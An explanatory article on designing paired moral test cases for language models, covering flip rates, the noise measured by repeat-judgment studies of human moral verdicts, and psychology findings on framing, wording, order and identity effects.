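# Human pilot studies for paired moral test cases: do people also change their verdicts, and what does that mean for scoring a language model?

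## What is a paired moral test, and why try it on people first?

A paired moral test examines the moral judgments of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester writes two versions of a short story that differ only in one detail that the tester thinks should make no moral difference, such as a name, the weather, or somebody's sex. The tester asks the model for a verdict on each version and counts a fault if the verdicts differ. In a human pilot, people judge the same stories before any model does. People also change their verdicts, sometimes when nothing in the story has changed, and this affects what a tester can conclude when a model does it.

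### One pair, and the words for talking about it

Here is an invented example.

- Version A: A man finds a wallet with $300 in it. He keeps the money because his rent is due.
- Version B: A woman finds a wallet with $300 in it. She keeps the money because her rent is due.

The respondent answers "wrong" or "not wrong" to each version. The two versions form a *paired case*. The *varied feature* is the finder's sex, and the *invariance claim* is the tester's claim that this feature should not change the verdict.

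A *flip* is one respondent, human or model, giving different verdicts on two presentations. For example, a respondent flips by answering "wrong" for the man and "not wrong" for the woman, or by answering "wrong" on Monday and "not wrong" on Tuesday for the identical story about the man. The *flip rate* is the share that flips, and it always needs a stated denominator. It is a share of respondents if 100 people judge the wallet pair, but a share of pairs if one model judges 200 different pairs.

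Suppose 100 people judge both versions, with these (invented) results:

| | "Wrong" for the woman (B) | "Not wrong" for the woman (B) |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" for the man (A) | 60 | 10 |
| "Not wrong" for the man (A) | 6 | 24 |

Sixteen people flipped, so the flip rate is 16%. The *net shift* is the share of respondents giving a particular verdict on version B minus the share giving it on version A. Here 66% call the woman's act wrong and 70% the man's, so the net shift is −4 percentage points. It is smaller in size than the flip rate because flips in opposite directions cancel. If 20 people flipped each way, the net shift would be zero even though 40% of respondents flipped.

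Some of those sixteen people might have changed their answer even if they had read the same version twice. To estimate how many, the researcher shows people one version twice, A then A or B then B, and records the percentage who change their answer, called the *repeat flip rate*. Suppose it is 12% for A and 14% for B. The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate across versions minus the average of the two repeat rates, which here is 16 − 13 = 3 percentage points. In this example, a second reading alone could account for about 13 of the 16 points that looked like an effect of the finder's sex.

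The table requires a *within-subject design*, in which each participant judges both versions. In a *between-subject design*, each participant judges only one, and the researcher compares groups. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide for social scientists, explains that this comparison is informative because participants are assigned a version at random, so a difference between the groups reflects the difference in versions plus random noise. However, the design can't show whether any individual's verdict changes. A between-subject pilot of the wallet pair would estimate the −4-point difference but wouldn't show that sixteen people changed their verdicts.

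To show that an edit makes no difference, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance (say, 5 points). Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence, because a very small study would miss almost any difference.

### Why testers use pairs

Software engineers faced the underlying problem long before language models. They often had to test a program without an "oracle", a way to tell whether its output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking the answer directly is about as hard as computing it, but a tester can run the program again from the destination back to the start. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the right distance.

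Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines it as an implication that if one relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs. For the wallet pair, the input relation is "B is the same story as A except for the finder's sex" and the output relation is "the two verdicts match". The test reports a fault when the input relation holds but the output relation does not.

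Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made this a routine tool for language software under the name "invariance test". In one test, they swapped place names in tweets addressed to airlines (such as Cuba for Canada) and checked whether a program that rates the tone of a text changed its rating. Google's commercial product changed its rating in 20.8% of cases. They also described the directional test, in which the edit should move the answer in a known direction. A directional version of the wallet story might have the man look for the owner first.

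Paired tests are attractive partly because they save labor. As Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*, a tester can define a relation once and then apply it to any number of inputs, without people labeling the right answer to each.

A further reason to use paired tests for moral questions is that the right answer may be in dispute or may not exist. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer, while 41% looked at consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to the reliance on reference answers because there is often no single correct verdict where reasonable people can disagree. A paired test seems to avoid this objection. Someone who thinks keeping the $300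 is theft and someone who thinks rent comes first can still agree that the man and the woman should get the same verdict.

A model that answers "not wrong" to every story passes every invariance test, so passing doesn't show that its verdicts are right. Cho and colleagues could measure how often such tests miss wrong answers because they ran their relations on tasks with known right answers, such as answering questions about a passage. In about 27% of their tests, the outputs matched as required although the answer to the original input was incorrect. In about 11%, the original answer was correct but the pair exposed a mismatch, which marking that answer alone would have missed.

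### What a mismatch can mean

The test is valid only if the invariance claim is true. The reversed-route check works for networks where every link runs both ways, but Chen and colleagues note that it does not apply to directed graphs, which are like towns with one-way streets. A tester who forgot this would report a bug in a correct program.

In arithmetic, the relation can be stated exactly, as with the square of 7 and the square of −7, which are equal. In ordinary language, the edit itself can go wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and found mismatches in 18% of them. They checked more than 900 of these mismatches by hand and judged only about 62% to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was the edit. For example, one relation called for a misspelling that should leave a question intact, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul"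 in a question about Chile. An edit that works for one task can also be wrong for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" is harmless in most questions but may legitimately raise the score of a film review.

Running the model again doesn't get rid of these false alarms either. The same researchers repeated the failing tests until each had ten runs. Among the mismatches they had classified by hand, 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms caused by a bad edit. A bad edit stays bad on every run, so a tester who keeps only the mismatches that recur most reliably will tend to keep the defective pairs.

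These tasks mostly had answers that a careful reader could settle. In a moral test the tester also needs the varied feature to be morally irrelevant, and no amount of careful reading settles that. So when a model answers "wrong" for the man and "not wrong" for the woman, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The edit changed more in the story than the finder's sex.
- The finder's sex does matter morally here, and the invariance claim is false.
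- The model's answers to this story are unstable, and it would have flipped on two copies of version A.
- The finder's sex moved the verdict and should not have.

Only the last is the fault the tester was looking for.

### Three jobs for a human pilot

A pilot can serve three purposes, and each needs its own data. Suppose the pilot finds that 16% of people flip on the wallet pair. That number alone isn't enough to conclude that the pair is badly written, that people's answers are noisy, or that a model with a flip rate of 15% is no worse than a person.

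A pilot study with people can help check whether an edit changed only what the tester meant to change. A text comparison shows that a few words differ, but readers fill in what a story leaves out. If the story says the finder is a woman, some readers may picture a single mother, and they may judge her less harshly because of the children they imagine.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in political science. They asked 3,080 Americans about a military strike on an unnamed country that was building nuclear weapons, telling some that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They also asked placebo questions about background facts that the edit was not supposed to affect, such as the country's region, wealth, majority religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the story, the two groups'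 answers differed on every placebo question. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country that was friendlier to America. Telling respondents to treat the situation as a general one did not help.

Adding details to a case mainly made readers' beliefs about those details more similar. In another of their experiments, the edit was a welfare applicant's name, either Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker brought readers' beliefs about the two women closer together on most points, but their beliefs still differed on how poor each had been as a child and how likely each was to have another baby.

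The stories that worked best let chance decide the varied feature, such as whether an assassin's bullet kills a president or only wounds him. Readers then have less reason to infer anything else from that feature. Dafoe and colleagues could not see how to write such a story for race, and the finder's sex looks just as hard.

For the wallet pair, a pilot could ask whether the finder has children at home and roughly what he or she earns. If the answers differ between versions, the pair varies more than the finder's sex. The tester should then decide whether to treat that as a flaw in the pair, because assuming that a woman has children might be the sort of stereotype the test is supposed to catch. Without these placebo questions, the tester won't know about the difference.

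The repeat flip rate measures human noise, meaning how often people change their verdict when they see an identical story twice. To measure it, a pilot has to show some people the same story twice, rather than only contrasting A with B. The rate shows how much of the human 16% to discount, but it doesn't measure how unstable the model is. For that, the tester has to give the model identical copies too.

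A human pilot study can measure how often people change their verdicts on paired cases, which gives a rate to compare with the model's. The two rates have to count the same thing. If 16% of respondents change their verdict on one wallet story, that figure isn't comparable to a model changing its verdict on 15% of 200 pairs. The comparison would need the average human rate across the same 200 pairs, from people who saw the same wording and answer options as the model.

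*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons, gives an idea of the detail a report on a human pilot needs, since its requirements for human baselines are not specific to chemistry. Under the standard, developers who report a human baseline must state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the developers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarize the human results with a measure other than the mean or the one they used for the model, they must justify that choice.

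None of the three jobs proves that the varied feature is morally irrelevant. Even if the placebo answers match, hardly anyone flips on a repeat, and the excess flip rate is zero, the pilot shows only that the finder's sex did not affect these people's verdicts when they were asked in this way. They might still all be overlooking something. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Nor would many flips prove that the feature is relevant, since people may have noticed a reason or shown a prejudice, and the count would be the same either way.

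### Two cheaper checks

Most testers who check their pairs at all do something less expensive than a pilot.

The easiest option is for authors to rely on their own edits. The 100 scenarios in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) came from the experimenter, who left human-labelled scenarios to later work. Thirty of them vary a person's demographic details, which include criminal history and occupation as well as race and gender. In some stories, a reasonable person would want to know about the criminal history. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a prompt to request a change to "exactly ONE morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather or time of day. The prompt rules out changes that could affect moral judgment, but it cannot guarantee that the edits comply. Moving a scene from morning to evening makes no difference in the wallet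 story, but it could greatly change how people judge a man following a stranger home.

The other option is to have annotators rate the pairs, typically on whether the two texts mean the same apart from the intended change. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly demanding version. Raters filled in a form about each pair, including, among other things, what class of standard it involved and whether one option was better, and a majority rule decided which pairs to keep. For some later pairs, three language models replaced the human raters after the researchers compared the models' answers with those of five human annotators. All three models passed that comparison, although one of the five humans would have failed part of it when tested against the other four.

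This catches clumsy edits and comes closer to moral judgment than a plain rating of meaning does. But the answers are used to classify each pair and decide whether to keep it. Annotators don't give a separate verdict on each version, so there are no flips to count. An annotator can truthfully report that the two wallet stories describe the same act, yet condemn the man and excuse the woman when asked about each story in turn.

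People's verdicts can also reveal a difference in meaning between two similarly worded cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. In one scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the reworded version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, and people disagreed with each other more. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from 3.7 to 3.81. The change in meaning was deliberate, so this was not an invariance pair, but a tester who had used that model to screen the pair would have seen nearly identical ratings and passed it as harmless. Newer and larger models may well do better, but checking that requires comparing their verdicts with people's.

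## How often do people change their verdict when the case stays the same?

The repeat flip rates of 12% and 14% in the wallet example were invented. Real ones are scarce because researchers rarely ask people the same moral question twice. The most detailed figures come from three studies that share an author, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. In these studies, people almost never changed their answer on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but roughly 10–20% of people answered contested cases differently the second time.

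### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas. In each, an agent can cause one person's death so that five others live. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again.

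On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, but many only became more or less sure of their verdict. The share who crossed the midpoint averaged 14% and ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. This share is a flip rate counted over respondents. People who crossed the midpoint usually moved a long way, by 3.6 points on average.

About 11% more switched to or from "neither". A tester who counts "neither" as a separate verdict would get a flip rate of about 25% from the same data. The tester needs to score the model's answers by the same rule, whichever one they pick.

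The flips were spread across many participants rather than coming from a careless few. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never flipped, 33% flipped once and 21% flipped more often. These figures are fairly close to the 40%, 40% and 20% or so that would be expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of flipping on each dilemma. Removing the few people who flipped most often would leave most of the flips in place.

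Psychologists more often report stability as a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if the first ratings perfectly predict the second and 0 if they don't help predict them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's correlations averaged 0.66. In an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), 122 adults judged sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions, and the correlation between people's average answers in each session was also 0.66.

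A pilot can't use a correlation in place of a flip rate. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, the dilemma with the fewest flips (8%) had a correlation of 0.61, while another with 12% flips had a higher correlation of 0.74. This is probably because a correlation depends on how much people's answers differ. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few changes can lower the correlation a lot.

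### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people many more times. Participants read short profiles of two kidney patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The profiles in the first of two experiments listed the years of life the patient would gain, child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes. Those in the second listed years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

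Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers had designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They analyzed responses from 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

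A participant's stability on a repeated choice between two patients was the percentage of times they chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picked the same patient in 8 sessions out of 10 was 80% stable and 20% unstable. Instability can't go above 50%, because stability is based on the more frequent choice.

| Type of repeated choice | Agreement between people | Average instability |
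|---|---|---|
| Easy (six choices, both experiments) | about 99% or more | 0.4–1.1% |
| Meant to be controversial, but most people agreed (two choices, first experiment) | 92% | 4.7% and 6.1% |
| Controversial (four choices, both experiments) | 53–72% | 10.3–14.2% |

The abstract gives 10–18% for controversial choices, but the highest average for any individual choice is about 14%. People varied widely around those averages. On the most disputed choice in the first experiment, 12 of the 19 participants gave the same answer every time, while four gave their usual answer only 60–70% of the time. In the second experiment, only 5 of 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six choices.

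The changes don't look like slips. When a window in the second experiment prompted participants to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. Leaving out quick answers didn't make the rest more stable. On the controversial choices, people took longer when they went against their usual answer. For one of these choices, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they went against it and 9.1 when they didn't.

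In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features, and each session again included six repeated choices, each shown twice. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lowest for the two choices in which seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other.

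### From instability to flips

Keswani and colleagues describe their 6–20% as how often people change their response, but they calculated the share of answers that went against a person's usual choice, as Boerstler and colleagues did. The flip rate, or how often a person answers differently when shown the same case twice, is usually higher than that share, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose a person reads the wallet story twice, answers "wrong" with probability p each time, and her first answer doesn't affect her second. The probability that she answers "wrong" and then "not wrong" is p(1 − p), and the probability of the reverse order is the same. Her total chance of changing her verdict is therefore 2p(1 − p).

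| Chance of answering "wrong" each time | Chance of a flip on two readings |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |

Someone who gives her usual verdict on a case nine times out of ten will still give two different verdicts almost one time in five when she judges it twice.

Converting the kidney figures also requires accounting for differences between people. If m is the share of a person's answers that go against her usual choice, her flip rate is about 2m(1 − m), so the average flip rate depends on both the mean and the spread of m. For the least stable choice in Boerstler and colleagues' data, m had a mean of 14.2% and a standard deviation of 14.1%, which gives an average flip rate of about 2 × (0.142 − 0.142² − 0.141²), or 20%. The same calculation gives 14–20% for all four controversial choices and 2% or less for the easy ones. The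 estimates for the controversial choices are about one percentage point too low because each person answered a limited number of times, but they are still close to the 8–20% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted directly.

The number of presentations affects instability more when it is small. A person who decided each verdict by tossing a fair coin would, on average, have an instability of 38% over ten presentations, 34% over six and 25% over two. This makes it hard to compare instability figures from studies with different numbers of presentations. A pilot that shows each version twice should report the flip rate itself.

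### Why close calls flip more

In the model, people change their verdicts most often when p is near 50%, which happens when the considerations on each side have about equal weight for the person judging the case.

Both kidney teams tested this explanation. They used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. In this kind of model, the gap between two patients' scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. With no gap, p and the flip rate are both 50%. With a gap of 1 on the model's scale, p is 73% and the flip rate is 39%. With a gap of 3, they are 95% and 9%.

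On the controversial choices, Boerstler and colleagues found that people with a larger gap between the two patients gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern after estimating the weights only from unrepeated choices, so the repeated answers could not influence both sides of the comparison. The number of features that differed between the patients mattered less. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, the patients differed on five features in one easy choice and in all three controversial ones, yet stability was 99% on the easy choice and 86–88% on the controversial ones.

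However, a case can divide a population without being a close call for anyone. Suppose half of all people say the action in the wallet story is wrong. The repeat flip rate would be 50% if everyone answered at random, but zero if each person always gave the same answer. One of the kidney choices split people 53% to 47%, but average stability was 86%, so most of that disagreement was between people who each had a fairly settled answer.

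A single survey puts a ceiling on the repeat flip rate. If a share q of the answers are "wrong", the rate can't exceed 2q(1 − q) under this model, and it reaches that level only if everyone has the same p. With 99% agreement, the ceiling is 2%, so the easy kidney choices were almost guaranteed to be highly stable. In the wallet example, 70% called the man's act wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 42%.

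### Did people have second thoughts?

A flip on an identical case isn't necessarily noise, because someone may have thought about the dilemma during the week, or discussed it with a friend, and changed their mind. To look for signs of this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought participants back for a third round, again after six to eight days. The final sample had 241 people, and the average flip rate between the second and third rounds was 12%.

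The odds of changing a verdict between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had already changed theirs between the first and second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not persist. If people had reconsidered the case, they should mostly have kept their new verdict.

That conclusion goes a little further than the number supports. An odds ratio compares people who flipped with people who didn't, and it doesn't give the share of flippers who went back to their first answer. In the simple model, a person flips twice in a row by answering "wrong", "not wrong", "wrong" or the reverse, and these two sequences together have probability p(1 − p). This is half the probability of the first flip, whatever p is, so pure noise would leave half of the new verdicts in place at the third round. To show that people had reconsidered, a researcher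 would need to find that clearly more than half of the changes lasted.

The participants' own accounts are better evidence. About 47% said they had thought about a dilemma or discussed it outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. Those who reported a change of mind accounted for only 19% of the flips, and the share explained by reconsideration may be even lower, because some of their flips may have been on dilemmas they hadn't reconsidered. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also measured open-mindedness and reflectiveness with questionnaires and puzzles. The scores hardly predicted who flipped, but this evidence is weaker because one of the questionnaires was not very reliable in this sample.

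Some of the change in the kidney study followed a pattern. Keswani and colleagues found that the steadier half of their participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important as the sessions went on. These participants might have been working out what they thought, or they might have been tired and taking a shortcut. The researchers point out that they can't tell which from the choices alone. Either way, treating each answer as independent of the last is only an approximation.

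### Reading a flip rate on a pair

Suppose a pilot finds that 16% of people flip between the man's and the woman's version of the wallet story. If only about 2% flip when asked about either version twice, the edit probably had an effect. If the story is as contested as the hardest kidney choices, with repeat flip rates around 20%, then 16% is no evidence of an effect. Interpreting the raw flip rate therefore requires the repeat flip rate for the same cases, which a control group can supply.

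Boerstler and colleagues had a similar problem in another part of their analysis. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. In the second experiment, the models agreed only 80% of the time. But when the researchers simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule in every session, the fitted models still agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the apparent change in how people decided could have come from the method.

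Under the 2p(1 − p) model, suppose a person calls the man's act wrong with probability a and the woman's with probability b. The person's chance of a flip across the versions is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), and the average of their two repeat flip rates is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). The difference is (a − b)², so the excess flip rate is the average across people of the squared change in probability.

This makes real effects look small. If the edit lowers everyone's chance of answering "wrong" from 90% to 80%, the flip rate across versions is 26% and the repeat rates are 18% and 32%. The excess over the average repeat rate of 25% is only one percentage point, though the share of "wrong" verdicts falls by 10 points on average. In the invented wallet example, the excess was 3 points, which corresponds to a typical change of about 17 points (the square root of 0.03) in each person's chance of answering "wrong".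 The net shift was only 4 points, so much of that change must have been in opposite directions for different people. An excess of 3 points can therefore reflect a substantial effect, though a pilot may be too small to distinguish it from zero.

### How far the kidney figures carry over

The variation between cases probably generalizes to other kinds of moral cases better than the exact flip rates do. In both kidney choices and sacrificial dilemmas, people flipped rarely on some cases and often on others, and the simple model gives a reason to expect this wherever people weigh competing considerations. But a repeat flip rate of 14% on a kidney choice is no reason to expect the same rate on a wallet story.

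Participants in the kidney task compared two patients on a list of features and had to pick one, whereas most paired moral tests ask for a verdict on a single act. Boerstler and colleagues warn that other kinds of moral choice might give very different results, and that doctors or patients might answer differently from people with nothing at stake. Their samples were also small and mostly American. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas do ask about a single act, but they are unusually hard by design. When the researchers compared the dilemmas' correlations with those of other moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, they found nothing unusual. This is somewhat reassuring, but a correlation doesn't measure how often people would change their verdict on an everyday story.

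Fewer than a third of the people who started Keswani and colleagues' study were in the final analysis. Those who remained may also have changed their verdicts less often than those who dropped out. If less careful people left early, the published figures are too low for an ordinary online sample.

None of the three studies repeated a case in exactly the same form. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds, and the kidney researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients from left to right, to make participants less likely to recognize a case and repeat their earlier answer from memory. As a result, any effect of a name or a position on the screen counts as instability, even though a name is the kind of detail that a paired test might vary.

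The studies also differ in timing. The dilemmas were repeated after a week, and the kidney sessions in the larger study were about two days apart on average. That study and Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment also showed each repeated choice twice within a session, but their stability figures pool all the presentations, so they don't give a separate rate for repeats within a session. A pilot that shows both versions in one sitting needs a repeat flip rate from one sitting too, because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

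## Do people change their verdict when a supposedly irrelevant feature changes?

Many people do, but the share depends heavily on the feature and the story around it. Psychologists have the most evidence about wording, a fair amount about the order in which people read cases, and much less about who the characters are. Most of their experiments were between-subject, meaning they compared different groups of people, so they measured the net shift in verdicts rather than how many individuals changed their verdicts.

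### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known example is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programs. One group reads that the safe program saves 200 people for certain, while the risky one has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group reads about the same programs described in terms of deaths, so they are told that 400 people die under the safe program. In the original study, 72% of the first group chose the safe program but only 22% of the second group did, a net shift of −50 percentage points.

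McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the options by their good outcomes in one version and by their bad outcomes in the other, without changing the expected results. In the experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50.

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, d = 0.50 means the groups' averages are 1 point apart.

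Converting d into percentage points for a yes/no verdict requires assumptions. Suppose people's disapproval of an act follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and they answer "wrong" when their disapproval passes a fixed threshold. An edit that makes the act look better then moves the curve down by d standard deviations.

| "Wrong" on version A | "Wrong" on version B if d = 0.22 | "Wrong" on version B if d = 0.50 |
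|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 31% |
| 70% | 62% | 51% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% |

The same d moves many more verdicts on a divisive case than on one where nearly everyone agrees.

The smaller value, 0.22, is McDonald and colleagues' estimate after correcting for publication bias, journals' preference for studies that find an effect. Their collection had few small studies with weak effects, and many results were right at the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The researchers added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the pattern of results symmetrical, which reduced the average effect by more than half. This correction assumes that missing studies caused the asymmetry, so 0.22 is uncertain. On an evenly divided question, an effect of 0.22 is a shift of about 9 percentage points, compared with 19 before the correction.

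The famous result is much larger than the average for experiments that used the original disease problem. Under the bell-curve assumption, its change from 72% to 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.4. The average was 0.55 before any correction for bias, or about 21 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

The average is also weak evidence about other stories. McDonald and colleagues sorted their effect sizes by scenario, and 207 of 243 came from the disease problem or a close variant, such as one with a different catastrophe or number of lives.

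Results for other stories are mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, found that answers to dilemmas depended strongly on whether the text spoke of killing or saving. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested 1,040 people on the classic trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one, and found no significant difference between two framings. An equivalence test indicated that any effect was very small. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* studied attitudes to the 1921 Tulsa Race Massacre and found that changing how the text assigned blame made a difference only among participants who already knew about the massacre.

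### The word for the verdict

The wording of the question can matter too. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people rate 15 acts on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation. Each participant rated the acts using one randomly assigned word: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The researchers found no effect of the word on the pair of cases that included keeping a lost wallet.

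The choice of word did affect ratings of victimless and disgusting acts, but the average ratings stayed on the same side of the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words. However, some individuals' ratings can cross the midpoint even when the average does not.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, dispute the conclusion. They asked 660 people to judge the same dilemmas, in which an agent could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm, under several question wordings. People condemned the act more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it, or whether it was the "best action", than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. The result is less secure than the sample size suggests, because wording did not improve the statistical model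 when they analyzed the data by dilemma rather than by participant.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also varied whether the story described the act as legal. Average condemnation on a seven-point scale was 3.35 when the act was legal and 4.37 when it carried a prison sentence. Legal status had the largest effect on answers about whether the act was impermissible. A tester who asks "Is this permissible?" should therefore check that an edit doesn't change what readers assume about the law.

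### What people read just before

In O'Hara and colleagues' data, the order of three trolley cases had a much larger effect. In the switch case, the agent diverts the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes a man into the trolley's path. In the loop case, which falls between them, the agent diverts the trolley to a side track that rejoins the main line, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. Half the participants read the cases in the order switch, loop, footbridge, and the other half read them in reverse.

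Everyone therefore read the loop case second. Averaged over the eight question wordings, its condemnation rating was about 3.0 among people who had just read the switch case and 4.9 among those who had just read the footbridge case. That difference is about five times the 0.36-point difference between "wrong" and "blameworthy". Across all three cases, the order effect was d of about 0.6, which corresponds to about 23 percentage points on an evenly divided yes/no question under the bell-curve assumption.

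Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the effects of order or wording. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found no sign that these effects were smaller among philosophers, even those who specialized in the issues the scenarios raised. But order doesn't always matter. Petrinovich and O'Neill found an order effect in a series built from a single kind of dilemma and no major effect in two other series.

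### Who the victim is

Like the wallet pair, an experiment by Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, varies a person's identity, in this case race. The researchers first asked people directly about the invariance claim, which writers of paired tests could also do. They gave 238 students a list of facts about a victim and asked which should influence a judgment about harming that person for a greater good. Of these students, 87% said race was irrelevant and 80% said gender was, but only 38% said age was. A pair that varied the victim's age would therefore have started from an invariance claim that most of these students rejected.

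In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of the footbridge case. For half of them, the man who died was called Tyrone Payton and his death saved 100 members of the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was Chip Ellsworth III and his death saved 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Uhlmann and colleagues expected readers to picture Tyrone as Black and Chip as white. Liberals were more willing to endorse sacrificing Chip than sacrificing Tyrone, while more conservative participants showed no reliable difference.

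That pair varied the people saved as well as the victim. In a second experiment with 176 people, the researchers changed only the name of a badly injured man thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. The same political pattern appeared, but there was no reliable difference between the names when averaged over everyone, so a pilot that reported only the net shift would have missed the pattern.

The name was also an imperfect way to vary race. When the researchers asked 80 of the participants to guess the man's race, 79% of those who read about Chip said white, and 64% of those who read about Tyrone said Black. The political pattern held when the researchers excluded participants who didn't guess the intended race.

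Uhlmann and colleagues ran a later experiment with 144 students early in the Iraq War. This time, conservatives shifted. They were more accepting of a military attack that killed civilians when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference. The size and direction of an identity effect can therefore depend on who takes part and on what is in the news.

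People are bad at predicting whether a feature will influence their verdicts. In the lifeboat experiment, 92% of respondents said they would have given the same answers if the man had been of another race. In two experiments with representative British samples, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people noticed inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). Asking people whether the finder's sex matters can therefore test whether they support the invariance claim, but it can't replace collecting their verdicts on the two stories.

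### What group averages hide

Suppose 60% of one group call an act wrong after reading version A, and 40% of another group do so after reading version B. Very different populations could produce those figures:

| Population | Flip rate across versions | Repeat flip rate | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% always say "wrong", 40% never do, and 20% say it only for A | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
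| Each person says "wrong" to A with probability 60% and to B with probability 40% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 20% always say "wrong", 20% never do, 40% say it only for A, and 20% say it only for B | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

The net shift is −20 points in every row, so a between-subject experiment can't distinguish these populations. An earlier review (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that about 80% of the moral intuitions in such experiments don't change with the framing. McDonald and colleagues reject that inference, which is valid only if nobody changes in the opposite direction and nobody's answers vary by chance.

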